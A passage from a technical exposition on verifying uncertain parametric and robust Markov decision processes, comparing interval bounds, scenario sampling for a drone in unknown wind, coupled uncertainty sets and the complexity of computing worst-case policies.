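| Non-repudiation protocol | 100 | [0.1, 0.9] | out of memory | 1.0 s, 1 region |
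| Refuel | 18 | [10⁻⁶, 1 − 10⁻⁶] | 256 s, 2,288,977 regions | 0.02 s, 1 region |
| Herman, size 9 | 1 | [0.1, 0.9] | 302 s, 54,551 regions | 117 s, 18,971 regions |
| Nand (5, 25) | 2 | [0.1, 0.9] | 367 s, 131,069 regions | 173 s, 93 regions |
| Nand (5, 25) | 2 | [0, 0.8] | 2.2 s, 289 regions | 519 s, 69 regions |

Merging helps most when it removes nearly all the conflicts between states, as in the first two rows. After merging, the non-repudiation protocol with 100 parameters needs no splitting. The last row shows the drawback of merging. The polynomials for nand can have hundreds of terms, and finding the range of one on a region is slow. For a larger version of the circuit, the unmerged chain took 66 seconds on the range [0, 0.8], and the merged one did not finish within an hour.

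Both versions failed on some chains at the smallest margin. For a file-transfer protocol with four parameters, neither finished, for lack of time or memory. At a margin of 1 per cent, both succeeded with the same number of regions, and merging only added time. The slowest case took 611 seconds with merging and 384 without. For a maze with 15 parameters, memory ran out on all five regions at the smallest margin.

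Heck and colleagues write that merging never increases the number of regions, but their detailed results contain a few small increases, for example from 15,697 to 15,817 regions in a grid model. The links lost between exits or a different sequence of splits could cause these increases, which are tiny compared with the savings elsewhere.

Using intervals adds little running time by itself. Without merging, the interval version took an average of 1.46 times as long as the MDP version on the problems that both can handle and that took more than a second.

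In return, it can handle parameters that are switches, which take only the values 0 and 1. Heck and colleagues tested this on a controller that manages a device's power consumption. Sixteen switches give 65,536 possible controller designs, and two continuous parameters describe how often the device sends data. Analysing the designs one by one took 699 seconds. Treating the switches as parameters and splitting their ranges took 0.62 seconds and 128 regions, because a single interval chain was often enough to give the answer for several designs.

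## A drone flying in unknown wind

Parameter lifting works for a handful of parameters. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) describes a test case with 900, and halving the range of each one just once would produce about 10²⁷¹ boxes. In this model, a drone has to carry a load from one end of a valley to the other while avoiding obstacles. The model divides the air into a grid of cells, and its state records the drone's cell, the weather (sunny or stormy) and the general direction of the wind. At each step the drone moves one cell in one of six directions, and the wind may carry it one cell further downwind, with a probability that depends on the wind speed. The parameters describe how the weather affects the drone in each zone of the valley and how the weather changes during the day, so one parameter can set the transition probabilities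 of many states.

### Wind from both sides

Suppose, as a simplified flight, that a drone passes 20 obstacles, alternately on its left and on its right, and the wind stays the same all day. The wind pushes the drone into an obstacle on the left with probability *w* and into one on the right with probability 0.1 − *w*, where *w* is between 0 and 0.1. The drone gets past a pair of obstacles with probability (1 − *w*)(0.9 + *w*), which is between 0.9 and 0.9025, so it completes the flight with probability between 0.349 and 0.358.

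The interval model gives every obstacle its own crash probability in [0, 0.1]. The adversary can therefore blow the drone toward each obstacle, to the left when the obstacle is on the left and to the right when it is on the right. The lower bound on the probability of passing all 20 obstacles is 0.9²⁰ = 0.122, and the upper bound is 1. The wind directions conflict in the same way as the choices in the game of the gambler who switches sides.

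Now suppose that each obstacle has its own independent wind, with a crash probability drawn uniformly from [0, 0.1]. All 20 winds can be at their worst on the same day, so 0.122 is now a true worst case, but such days are extremely rare. On 99 days in 100, the probability of completing the flight is above about 0.26. The interval bound is correct here, but it describes only the worst possible day, and someone planning a delivery service may care more about the other days.

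### Drawing whole environments

Badings and colleagues assume that the parameters follow some probability distribution. The distribution can be unknown, but it must be possible to draw independent samples from it, for example from historical weather records. Each draw fixes all 900 parameters and turns the model into an ordinary MDP, which standard software can solve. Such a complete set of transition probabilities is called an environment here. Because each draw sets all the probabilities for the whole flight, sampling preserves the links between successors, between states and between time steps, and it keeps rare combinations of winds rare.

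Badings and colleagues estimate the share of days on which some policy reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.9. From 5,000 sampled environments, they conclude with 99.99 per cent confidence that such a policy exists on at least 90.6 per cent of days if all wind directions are equally likely. If the wind blows north or west twice as often as in other directions, the figure falls to about 77 per cent. The analysis took 9.5 minutes.

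The simplest guarantee of this type concerns the worst of N samples. Let λ be the lowest success probability among them, and suppose that more than a share ε of all winds would do worse than λ. Then every one of the N samples must have missed the worst ε of winds, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this equal to a small number β gives

ε = 1 − β^(1/N)

With 200 samples and β = 10⁻⁵, ε is 0.056. Someone who draws 200 winds and notes the lowest success probability can therefore expect at least 94.4 per cent of all winds to give a success probability at least that high. This is wrong only if the draw was unusually lucky, which happens at most once in 100,000 times. The same calculation applied to the log of failure-free steps in the two-state machine.

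The formula does not depend on the number of states, the number of parameters or the horizon. Raising the confidence by reducing β from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ only doubles the number of samples, but reducing ε can take many more. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 11,508 samples. A longer formula applies when the analyst fixes the target in advance and some samples miss it. For example, if 20 of 100 sampled days miss the target, then with 99 per cent confidence at least 62 per cent of all days meet it.

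These figures are about whether a good policy exists for each wind. To use such a policy, the drone has to learn the day's wind parameters before take-off and compute the policy for them.

### One policy for every wind

A drone flying in unknown wind needs a single policy that works in most conditions. In *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023) look for the policy with the highest worst-case success probability over 200 sampled environments, and compare several ways of finding it.

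One way is to build an interval MDP. For each transition, the program takes the smallest and largest probabilities among the 200 samples as the ends of the interval. Robust value iteration then gives a policy and a lower bound. The intervals do not record which sample each extreme came from, so the adversary can again blow the drone to both sides, which Rickard and colleagues consider unlikely in reality.

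The other methods keep each sample whole. One treats the problem as a game in which one player picks a policy and an opponent picks one of the 200 environments. The players may randomise, so the solution is a probability distribution over policies. The drone draws one policy from it before take-off and follows that policy throughout. Standard algorithms can solve these games, but they need a table with a row for every deterministic policy. The smallest benchmark apart from a toy model has about 10⁴⁶ of these, and the method ran out of time on everything except the toy model.

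Rickard and colleagues therefore propose a subgradient method that improves one policy step by step. The policy assigns each state a probability for each action, and all actions start out equally likely. The program evaluates the policy in every sampled environment, finds the one with the lowest success probability, and adjusts the action probabilities to raise it. It then repeats this with smaller and smaller adjustments. At every step the opponent can choose only among 200 complete environments, so it cannot combine parts of different ones.

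The table shows their results for the drone, all computed from 200 sampled environments with β = 10⁻⁵. The last method in each group, from Badings and colleagues, computes a new policy for every wind. The guaranteed probability is the λ that the method returns. The risk bound is the largest share of winds for which the actual probability may fall below λ, and the next column gives the share for which it did in a test on fresh samples.

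| Wind | Method | Guaranteed probability | Risk bound | Share of fresh winds below it | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All directions equal | Intervals | 0.065 | 1 | 0.015 | 238 s |
| | Subgradient | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.077 | 85,719 s |
| | New policy for each wind | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 978 s |
| More often to the west | Intervals | 0.012 | 1 | 0.000 | 210 s |
| | Subgradient | 0.102 | 0.440 | 0.068 | 58,612 s |
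| | New policy for each wind | 0.198 | 0.056 | 0.002 | 804 s |
| More often to the north | Intervals | 0.050 | 1 | 0.001 | 196 s |
| | Subgradient | 0.444 | 0.163 | 0.095 | 92,440 s |
| | New policy for each wind | 0.564 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 811 s |

Keeping the samples whole gives a guaranteed probability three to nine times as high as using intervals does, but it increases the run time from about four minutes to between 16 and 26 hours. These probabilities are not comparable with the earlier target of 0.9, because they refer to the worst of 200 winds and Rickard and colleagues add a discount factor to the model.

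Computing a new policy for each wind gives the best results, but only if the drone knows the wind. When Rickard and colleagues computed a policy for one sampled wind and tested it in another, the probability of success was below the guarantee in 75 to 80 per cent of tests.

The intervals do much better on smaller models. For the smallest version of a two-parameter protocol that lets processes agree on a value, all the methods returned a probability of 0.967. On a four-parameter model of a vehicle, the intervals gave 0.721 and the subgradient method 0.720. For a version of the agreement protocol with 22,656 states, the interval method finished in about half an hour, while the subgradient method ran out of time. Intervals lose a lot of precision only when the worst parameter values conflict between states that matter, as in the drone model.

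The drone's interval bound may be low because the adversary can combine winds that never occur together, or because preparing for such combinations makes the policy itself poor. The published figures don't separate these effects. The interval policy's performance did fall below 0.065 in 1.5 per cent of new winds, so the policy itself is sometimes bad, in addition to having a pessimistic bound.

### How the risk bound depends on the samples

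The simple formula for ε applies to the worst of N separate numbers. Finding one policy for all the samples is a harder case, because the policy is fitted to the same samples used to evaluate it. The more samples influence the policy, the weaker the evidence that its good results on them will carry over to a new sample.

Rickard and colleagues use a theorem of Garatti and Campi, from a field called scenario optimisation, that takes this into account. It counts the support samples, meaning those whose removal would change the solution. For the subgradient method these are the environments in which the policy's success probability equals the lowest value λ. With *k* support samples among N, one solves

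C(N, *k*) *t*^(N−*k*) = (β/2N) Σ C(*i*, *k*) *t*^(*i*−*k*) + (β/6N) Σ C(*i*, *k*) *t*^(*i*−*k*)

for *t*, where C(N, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of N. The first sum runs from *i* = *k* to N − 1 and the second from N + 1 to 4N. The equation has two solutions, and the smaller one gives ε = 1 − *t*.

With N = 200 and β = 10⁻⁵, a single support sample gives ε = 0.086, nine give 0.163, 20 give 0.245 and 52 give 0.440. The last three values are the subgradient method's risk bounds in the table, so 20 of the 200 samples determined the policy for the even wind. Under that policy, with 99.999 per cent confidence over the draw of the 200 environments, there is a probability of at least 0.755 that the drone's success probability in a fresh environment is at least 0.195. If 2,000 samples still produced only 20 support samples, ε would fall to about 0.026, but each step of the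 subgradient method would evaluate ten times as many environments.

The theorem assumes that the support samples alone would give the same policy as all the samples. Rickard and colleagues assume this for the subgradient method without proving it, and their evidence that the method converges is numerical. The tests on new winds are reassuring, since the observed shares of 0.068 to 0.095 are well inside the bounds.

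For the interval MDP, every sample that sets an end of at least one interval counts as a support sample. If the 900 parameters vary independently, the probability that a given sample is neither the smallest nor the largest on any of them is 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.0001. Nearly all 200 samples therefore count, and the risk bound is 1, which gives no guarantee. The bound is also 1 for the benchmarks with only two parameters, where few samples should be extreme, and Rickard and colleagues do not explain why.

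A simple way to avoid the count is to fix the policy, draw 200 new environments that were not used to choose it, and record its success probability in each. The lowest of these values then has ε = 0.056, whichever method produced the policy. It may be somewhat lower than the λ from the first 200 samples, but for the interval policy it could easily be higher, because no adversary mixes the environments in this check.

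### Environments known only from flights

The methods so far use the transition probabilities of each sampled environment directly. On a real day these probabilities are unknown, and one can only fly the drone and record what happens. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, certify a policy under this restriction, using new samples in the way just described.

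The experiment uses 600 sampled environments, half to train a policy and half to check it. Up to a million trajectories are recorded in each environment, and their counts give an interval MDP that contains the true environment with probability 0.9999. One training method merges the interval MDPs of all 300 training environments into one, using the lowest lower bound and highest upper bound for each transition, and computes a robust policy for the result. The other trains a policy by reinforcement learning, concentrating on the environment where the policy does worst. The check runs the interval recursion separately on each of the remaining 300 interval MDPs with the policy fixed. The adversary can still combine extreme values, but only within the narrow intervals of a single environment.

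The guarantee has to cover two sources of error. The 300 environments may not represent the rest, and some of the 300 lower bounds may be wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues require only that most of the bounds hold, because the confidence that all 300 hold is just 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 0.970, and the aim is 99 per cent. They count the few environments whose bounds might be wrong as ones in which the policy fails, which raises the risk bound slightly.

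The drone model has 15 parameters and 4,096 states, so its figures cannot be compared with those in the table. The policy's lowest success probability over the true environments, which the program is not given, was 0.711. The certified value was 0.710, with a risk bound of 0.027. When the policy was tested in 1,000 new environments, its success probability fell below the certified value in 0.3 per cent of them.

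This policy came from the merged intervals, and it beat the one from reinforcement learning, which reached 0.671. So merging the environments can produce a good policy even though it can produce a poor bound. In a different benchmark, where a rover has to stay in radio contact, reinforcement learning found a policy that succeeds with probability 0.0002. The method certified that value too, so a certificate doesn't imply that the policy is good.

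An analyst can also ignore the worst few environments, which raises both the certified probability and the risk bound. For the drone, leaving out the worst five of the 300 environments raises the risk bound from 0.027 to 0.052, and leaving out the worst ten raises it to 0.075. In the test, the shares of environments that fell below the new certified probabilities were 0.023 and 0.057.

The amount of data required is a serious limitation. The check alone takes 300 million flights, a million in each of 300 environments, so the results come from simulation. Fewer flights also give a valid certificate, but with wider intervals and a lower certified probability. Over a long mission, the recursion widens the bound for each environment, as earlier sections described.

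Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, remove this last source of widening by not building a model. They run a finished policy many times in each sampled environment to compute a lower confidence bound on its success probability, then combine these bounds into one guarantee for the next environment. In their example, a robot must take five steps and slips with probability *p* at each, so it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. With 250 sampled values of *p* and 1,000 runs for each, they obtain a certificate at 99 per cent confidence that is close to the true curve.

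Counting successes avoids the recursion, so the width no longer depends on the horizon. If a policy succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, 1,000 runs measure this to within about 0.03, whether the task takes five steps or 500. Longer tasks only make each run take longer. If the target has no time limit, a run cut off before reaching it counts as a failure, which keeps the lower bound valid. The method also works with continuous states, but it only evaluates a policy and doesn't help to find one.

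### What the sampled guarantee gives up

The strongest argument for sampling is that it can give useful answers for models like the drone's, in which an adversary has hundreds of parameters to exploit. It also requires no formula for how the parameters enter the transition probabilities. Badings and colleagues add that a drone may be able to fly in most weather even though no policy can cope with a rare storm. If the drone must succeed under every parameter value, the storm makes that requirement impossible to meet, and the operator learns nothing about ordinary days.

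Someone responsible for safety can reply that the storm is what matters. A risk bound of 0.056 allows about 20 bad days a year, and 0.245 allows 89. The guarantee limits the number of bad days but not their severity, so the drone could be certain to crash on each of them. Lowering the bound to one day in a million at the same confidence would take about 11.5 million sampled environments.

The samples must also come from the distribution of winds that the drone will meet in use. If every wind pattern is at most twice as frequent in use as in sampling, the share of bad environments at most doubles, from 0.056 to 0.112. This limit doesn't hold for patterns missing from the sampled distribution, so samples taken in summer give no guarantee for winter. The samples must be independent too, and 200 consecutive days are not, because one day's weather resembles the next.

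A worst-case bound over a set of parameters avoids all of this, provided that the set contains the true parameters. Intervals from 200 samples don't meet this condition. If the 900 parameters vary independently, a new environment has only about a 0.0001 probability of lying inside all of the intervals, even though the intervals include combinations that hardly ever occur. For a worst-case guarantee, the ranges have to come from elsewhere, such as physical limits on wind speed.

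A guarantee that covers 94 per cent of environments is meaningful for a drone, because it flies on many days. It is less useful for a factory with a single machine of unknown reliability, because that machine may be among the other 6 per cent. For this case, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* offers a guarantee that does not exclude any share of environments. It uses data from the one system and known formulas for its transition probabilities to narrow down the parameters.

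The example there is a rover that communicates over two unreliable channels. Suppose its chance of getting a message through is 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* in one place, 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* in another and 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* in a third, where *a* and *b* are the unknown reliabilities of the channels. If data from the first two places put both chances between 0.7 and 0.8, adding the two ranges puts *a* + *b* between 1.4 and 1.6. The chance in the third place is then also between 0.7 and 0.8, even if the rover has never been there. Without data from the third place, an interval estimated separately for it would have to be [0, 1].

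With high confidence, the resulting region contains the true parameters, so a policy's worst case over the region is a valid lower bound for the real system. The region couples the states, so practical versions replace it with larger, rectangular sets, which again allow some impossible combinations. These versions also depend on the formulas being correct, whereas the drone's sampled guarantee depends on the weather records.

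## A hundred-stage process estimated from data

The rover's data narrowed the range of its success probabilities because known formulas linked the three places. Often no such formulas exist, and each transition probability is estimated from its own log. Interval models still give wider bounds than necessary in this case, because they allow for all the estimates being wrong in the same direction, which rarely happens when the errors are independent.

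A process has 100 stages in sequence, each with a true failure probability of 0.01. One failure ends the run, so the overall failure probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634. An analyst who doesn't know the probabilities runs 10,000 trials of each stage. Suppose each stage fails exactly 100 times, so that every estimate is 0.01. The standard error of each estimate is σ = √(0.01 × 0.99/10,000) = 0.000995. The analyst wants a range that contains the overall failure probability with 99 per cent confidence, and treats the errors as normally distributed.

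### Three ways to use the same data

An interval model needs a separate interval for each stage, and all 100 must hold at once. If each held with 99 per cent confidence, all of them would hold with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. The usual correction divides the permitted error of 0.01 by the number of estimates, so each interval gets 99.99 per cent confidence and extends 3.89 standard errors to either side instead of 2.58. This gives [0.0061, 0.0139]. The probability of overall failure is 0.46 if the adversary sets all 100 stages to the lower end and 0.75 if it sets them all to the upper end. Exact binomial intervals would move these bounds to about 0.48 and 0.77.

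The correction adds little width. Even for a million estimates, the intervals would need to extend only 5.73 standard errors. Most of the width comes from letting the adversary make every error as large as possible in the same direction.

A joint confidence set limits the errors together. If the errors are independent, the sum of (error/σ)² over all stages stays below 135.8 with 99 per cent probability, and the parameter values that satisfy this limit form an ellipsoid around the estimates. An error of 3.89 standard errors adds 15.1 to the sum, so at most eight stages can be at the ends of their corrected intervals. The adversary does better by spreading the error evenly, because each shift adds to the sum in proportion to its square. It moves every stage by 1.17 standard errors, which gives bounds of 0.59 and 0.67 on the overall failure probability.

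The third way bounds the overall failure probability directly. This probability depends almost entirely on the sum of the 100 stage failure probabilities. Independent errors partly cancel in a sum, so the standard error of the sum is only √100 = 10 times that of one estimate. With 99 per cent confidence, the error in the sum is at most 2.58 × 10σ = 0.026, which gives bounds of 0.62 and 0.64.

| Method | Largest summed error | Lower bound | Upper bound |
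|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals, corrected | 0.387 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Joint ellipsoid | 0.116 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Direct bound on the sum | 0.026 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The interval method would need about 228 times as much data, or 2.3 million trials per stage, to make its summed error as small as the direct bound's. The direct bound is as narrow as the one we would get if we knew that all the stages shared a single failure probability, estimated it from the million pooled trials, and put the estimate into the constant-hazard formula for the failing machine. Running the whole process 10,000 times and counting failures would give a nearly as narrow interval, 0.634 plus or minus 0.012.

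### Growth with the number of stages

Over T stages, the intervals allow a summed error of T times the margin of one interval, and the correction makes that margin grow roughly as the square root of log T. The ellipsoid allows an error proportional to T, and the direct bound allows one proportional to √T. With a thousand stages, overall failure is almost certain and all the bounds approach 1, as they did for the failing machine. The table therefore shows the largest summed error divided by the summed failure probability of 0.01 × T.

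| Stages T | Separate intervals | Joint ellipsoid | Direct bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 15% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 39% | 12% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 10% | 0.3% |

The ellipsoid's share levels off because the ellipsoid has to cover errors in every direction. The errors of 100 estimates form a vector with a typical length of 10σ, so the ellipsoid's radius must be somewhat larger, at 11.65σ. The radius is the same in the direction in which all 100 errors are equal, although the error in that direction stays below 2.58σ with 99 per cent probability. A coupled set that limits every combination of parameters at once therefore still gives a bound that widens in proportion to T, even though the set excludes the worst corners of the box of intervals.

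The direct bound also corresponds to a coupled set, which contains all parameter values whose sum is within 0.026 of the estimated sum. This set contains the true values with 99 per cent probability, but it puts almost no constraint on the parameter of any single stage, so it is useful only for the question the analyst built it to answer.

### When the direct bound fails

The direct bound works for any chain whose reachability probability changes smoothly with the parameters. The analyst computes how much the result changes for a small change in each probability, then combines the errors, weighting each by this sensitivity. Here an error *e* in one stage changes the overall failure probability by about 0.37*e*.

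Suppose a controller chooses between two actions at each stage, both with the numbers above, and the analyst picks the policy that looks best on the data. A bound for a policy fixed in advance then no longer applies, as with the drone's policies. Correcting for all 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, as the intervals correct for many estimates, raises the largest summed error from 0.026 to 0.119, slightly more than for the ellipsoid. With this correction, the summed error grows in proportion to T because the logarithm of the number of policies does. Choosing the policy with half the trials and evaluating it with the other half is better, since it raises the summed error only to 0.036.

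The direct bound also assumes that the errors are independent. If a miscalibrated test rig shifted all the estimates by the same number of standard errors, the summed error would exceed 0.026 in about 80 per cent of cases, and the ellipsoid would miss the true values in 24 per cent. The corrected intervals would still hold, because dividing the permitted error probability among the estimates is valid however the errors are related.

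When failures are rare, the difference between the methods is even larger. Suppose each stage fails with probability 0.00001. The million trials then produce about ten failures, and most stages show none. The corrected upper limit for a stage without failures is 0.0009, so the interval bound on overall failure is about 0.09. The total of ten failures gives an upper limit of 0.002 on the summed failure probability, with 99 per cent confidence. These are exact count limits, because the normal approximation would give a stage with no failures a standard error of zero.

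### Likelihood regions

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem brought joint confidence sets into robust MDPs in 2013 as likelihood regions. A likelihood region contains every transition table under which the observed data are not much less probable than under the best-fitting table. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, use these regions as a standard example of coupled sets, because a larger deviation in one row must be offset by smaller ones elsewhere.

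For the 100 stages, the log-likelihood may fall at most 67.9 below its maximum, half of the 135.8 given above. The worst case again shifts every stage equally and gives bounds of 0.59 and 0.68, almost the same as the ellipsoid's.

The recursion can handle this region if it tracks how much of the 67.9 is left. The value of a stage then depends on both the number of stages remaining and the remaining budget. The budget is continuous, so a program has to round it. Dividing it into 10,000 units and rounding down the amount each stage uses keeps the bounds valid, since this only gives the adversary more room. Over 100 stages the adversary gains less than 100 units, or 1 per cent of the budget. The table grows from 100 entries to about a million.

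This method gives exact bounds because the stages form a single line. If the chain branches, an adversary who fixes the table in advance must divide the budget among all the states, including those the run will not visit. The recursion with a remembered budget instead lets the adversary spend it along whichever path the run takes, so its bounds are still valid but may be too wide.

### A cap on the number of deviations

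Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) use a simpler budget in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*. They start from a nominal table, the analyst's best estimate, and a set of possible deviations for each state, and they let at most D states deviate from their nominal rows. With D = 0 there is no uncertainty, and with D equal to the number of states the uncertainty set is rectangular.

If the states deviate independently with known probabilities, the analyst can choose D from a formula. Write S for the sum of the deviation probabilities and L for ln(1/δ). Then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of deviating states is at most

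S + (L/3) × (1 + √(1 + 18S/L))

Suppose each of the 100 stages normally fails with a known probability of 0.01, but a power cut can raise this to as much as 0.1, and each stage has a 5 per cent chance of a power cut. With S = 5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 13.5, so at most 13 stages are affected. An exact binomial calculation would give 11. Write Uₖ(*d*) for the upper bound on failure with *k* stages and *d* deviations left. For *d* ≥ 1 the recursion is

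Uₖ(*d*) = max{0.01 + 0.99 Uₖ₋₁(*d*), 0.1 + 0.9 Uₖ₋₁(*d* − 1)}

and for *d* = 0 only the first option remains. It needs 14 values per stage instead of one. The result is 1 − 0.99⁸⁷ × 0.9¹³ = 0.894, compared with 0.99997 if every stage can deviate.

The cap suits the estimated process less well, because almost every estimate is slightly wrong and almost every stage therefore deviates. A stage can instead be counted as deviating only if its true probability lies outside its ordinary 95 per cent interval. If half of the permitted error of 0.01 goes to the cap and half to wider intervals for the deviating stages, the cap is 14 stages. The adversary then sets 86 stages to the end of their narrow intervals and 14 to the end of their wide ones. The bounds are 0.54 and 0.71, narrower than with intervals alone but wider than with the ellipsoid. The width still grows in proportion to T, because the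 adversary shifts all the stages with narrow intervals in the same direction. The cap also grows with T. For 1,000 stages, each with a 5 per cent chance of deviating, the formula allows 73 deviations, and for longer processes the allowed share of stages approaches 5 per cent.

In a model with actions, the recursion computes a value for each combination of state, steps left and deviations left. At each step, the adversary either keeps the nominal row or uses one deviation to pick the worst row. The running time grows in proportion to D. However, this recursion solves the adaptive version, in which the adversary decides on each deviation during the run. Mannor and colleagues show that finding the best policy against an adversary who must pick the deviating states in advance is NP-hard, even if each state's possible rows form a line segment. The version with advance picks is tractable if only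 the rewards are uncertain, but that doesn't help with reachability.

The two adversaries can give different bounds when a chain branches. Suppose the system moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state fails with probability 0.01, or 0.1 if it deviates, and only one may deviate. An adversary who chooses in advance which state deviates reaches a failure probability of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055. An adversary who waits to see which state the system enters reaches 0.1.

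The adaptive version also assumes that the controller notices each deviation after it happens, since its best action may depend on how many deviations are left. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter choosing a route, where the deviations are storms. Grand-Clément points out that a controller who sees only the states usually cannot tell which row produced the last move. This does not matter in the 100-stage process because it has no controller.

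### Sets with a finite memory

The recursion for the cap works because the only thing that matters about the past is the number of deviations used. In *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu describe a class of sets that generalises this. They present it as a first attempt to find coupled sets that remain tractable.

When the adversary fixes the rows of some states, this can restrict the rows available to the remaining states. An uncertainty set is *k*-rectangular if, for every group of remaining states, the choices elsewhere leave at most *k* different sets of possibilities. A set that is rectangular by state has *k* = 1, because earlier choices restrict nothing. A cap of D deviations has *k* = D + 1. The recursion must track which of the *k* sets applies, so it needs at most *k* times as many states. Unions, intersections and products of such sets are also *k*-rectangular,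 although *k* may become very large.

A shared parameter with a continuous range doesn't fit this definition. In the two-state example with *y* = 1 − *x*, each value of *x* at A leaves one possible value of *y* at B, so letting *x* range from 0.1 to 0.9 produces infinitely many sets. If *x* can take only the nine values 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, then *k* = 10, for the nine single values and the unrestricted set. The recursion then gives the true two-step range, but so would nine ordinary calculations, one for each value of *x*. Similarly, a likelihood region is not k-rectangular unless the analyst rounds its budget.

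The method also assumes that the horizon is finite, that the system visits each state at most once, and that the controller sees every row the adversary has used. Grand-Clément calls the last assumption an important limitation and notes that it is unclear how to extend the method to infinite horizons.

### Factor models

Shared causes can also be modeled as a small number of factors. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) uses *r* unknown distributions over the next state, called factors, which each state and action mixes with its own known weights. For instance, a patient's next health state could depend on a few underlying conditions, with weights that differ between patients. The set is r-rectangular if each factor can vary independently. When *r* = 1, every state has the same unknown row, but the rectangular extension wrongly lets the rows differ.

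Goyal and Grand-Clément show how to compute the best robust policy efficiently, and that it need not randomise. They describe the model as much less conservative than rectangular sets. In later notes, Grand-Clément gives a simple reason why the model is tractable. Each step is equivalent to two steps, in which the system draws a factor with known probabilities and then draws the next state from that factor. Adding *r* states for the factors makes the model rectangular, so the recursion only has to record which factor the system has drawn.

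Grand-Clément also proves that the original set and its rectangular extension give every stationary policy the same worst-case return, provided that rewards do not depend on the next state. The worst choice for a factor is the distribution with the lowest average value over next states. Because the weights are never negative, this choice is worst for every state that uses the factor, so the recursion's separate choices are consistent with one another.

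Reachability needs only a reward for being in the target, so the same argument applies at each step of the recursion. Linking states through independent factors therefore does not narrow the reachability bounds. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's experiments, the policy from their factor set had a better worst case than the policy from a rectangular set. The factor set's own rectangular extension gives the same worst case as the factor set, so they must have compared it with a different rectangular set. The practical advantage of factors is that there may be far fewer numbers to estimate.

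Independent factors cannot represent the gambler's coin, which helps her at some positions and hurts her at others. Each position leads to different neighbours, so each would need its own factor, and the factors would all depend on *p*. The rover's two channels are not independent factors either, because the data limit their sum.

If rewards depend on the next state, even the case *r* = 1 is hard. Suppose a system moves between the points of a network, always choosing the next point from the same unknown distribution, and earns 1 whenever no line joins the old point to the new one. Grand-Clément shows that, with a discount factor of 1/2, the lowest return is 1 divided by the size of the largest group of points in which every pair is joined. Finding that size is NP-hard.

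### Why general coupled sets are hard

The NP-hardness of coupled sets, noted in the first section, holds even when the policy is fixed. Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, based on deciding whether a map of cities and one-way roads allows a round trip that visits every city exactly once.

A Markov chain travels along the roads, starting in one city and earning 1 each time it is there. The adversary can choose any transition table that uses only existing roads, provided that the probabilities of entering each city also add up to 1. This condition links the rows and means that, in the long run, the chain spends equal time in all the cities it keeps visiting. With *n* cities, the average time between visits to the starting city is therefore at most *n* steps.

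With a discount factor γ, the discounted return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). It equals this minimum only if every trip back to the starting city takes exactly *n* steps, which requires a round trip through all the cities. Computing the adversary's best result therefore determines whether the map has such a round trip, which is another NP-hard problem. The uncertainty set in this proof has simple linear constraints, and there is no controller. Without the condition on entering probabilities, the set would be rectangular and the recursion would solve the problem quickly.

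Several recent algorithms aim to make the computation practical for particular sets. According to Wang and Si's review, one group's method finds the exact worst case for general coupled sets but requires considerable computation. Another group identified a family of coupled sets that limit the total size of all deviations. They also found a polynomial-time evaluation method for when the limit applies to the sum of absolute deviations. For the 100 stages, such a limit gives bounds of about 0.60 and 0.67, slightly narrower than the ellipsoid's. But the sum of absolute errors also grows in proportion to T.

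### Policies with memory

Coupled sets also make good policies more complicated, because a controller may have to learn during the run, as it did with the two buttons. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a single factor determines the next state regardless of the current one, and the controller bets on whether the state will change. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees a return of −3.33, while a policy that bases all its later bets on one early observation guarantees −2.66.

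The best policy can also depend on where the system starts, whereas with a rectangular set one policy is best for every start. In the earlier example, the controller's gamble made *p* cancel out, but *p* does not cancel if the system always starts in the second state. Taking the gamble half the time could then lose 0.5 on average, so the safe action is best.

Grand-Clément shows that, with discounting, a policy can come as close to the optimum as desired by using the history for a limited number of steps and then following a fixed rule. The closer it has to come, the longer it must use the history.

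Wang and Si study controllers that maximise their long-run average reward against an adversary who fixes one table from any coupled set. They measure a policy by its regret, the difference between its total reward and what the best long-run average for the true table would have earned. If the regret grows more slowly than time for every table in the set, the policy's average reward approaches the best possible for the true table. No policy can guarantee more than the lowest of the best averages across the set, so a learning algorithm of this kind is optimal in the worst case without a robust recursion.

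The long-run average does not show the total shortfall from learning. The algorithms keep exploring, and this shortfall typically grows with the square root of time. Wang and Si therefore propose a policy that follows the best plan for the worst table while testing whether the observations fit that table. If the test rejects the table, the policy switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage. The policy's expected shortfall, measured against the worst-case average, stays below the same constant for every horizon.

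These results require the best long-run average to be the same from every starting state. Wang and Si construct a case without such a condition in which every policy's regret grows in proportion to time. A process that can fail permanently does not meet the requirement, because no policy can recover after a failure. In the 100-stage process, a controller cannot learn a stage's failure probability by trial and error during the run, since the first failure ends the run.

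## A continuous system divided into cells

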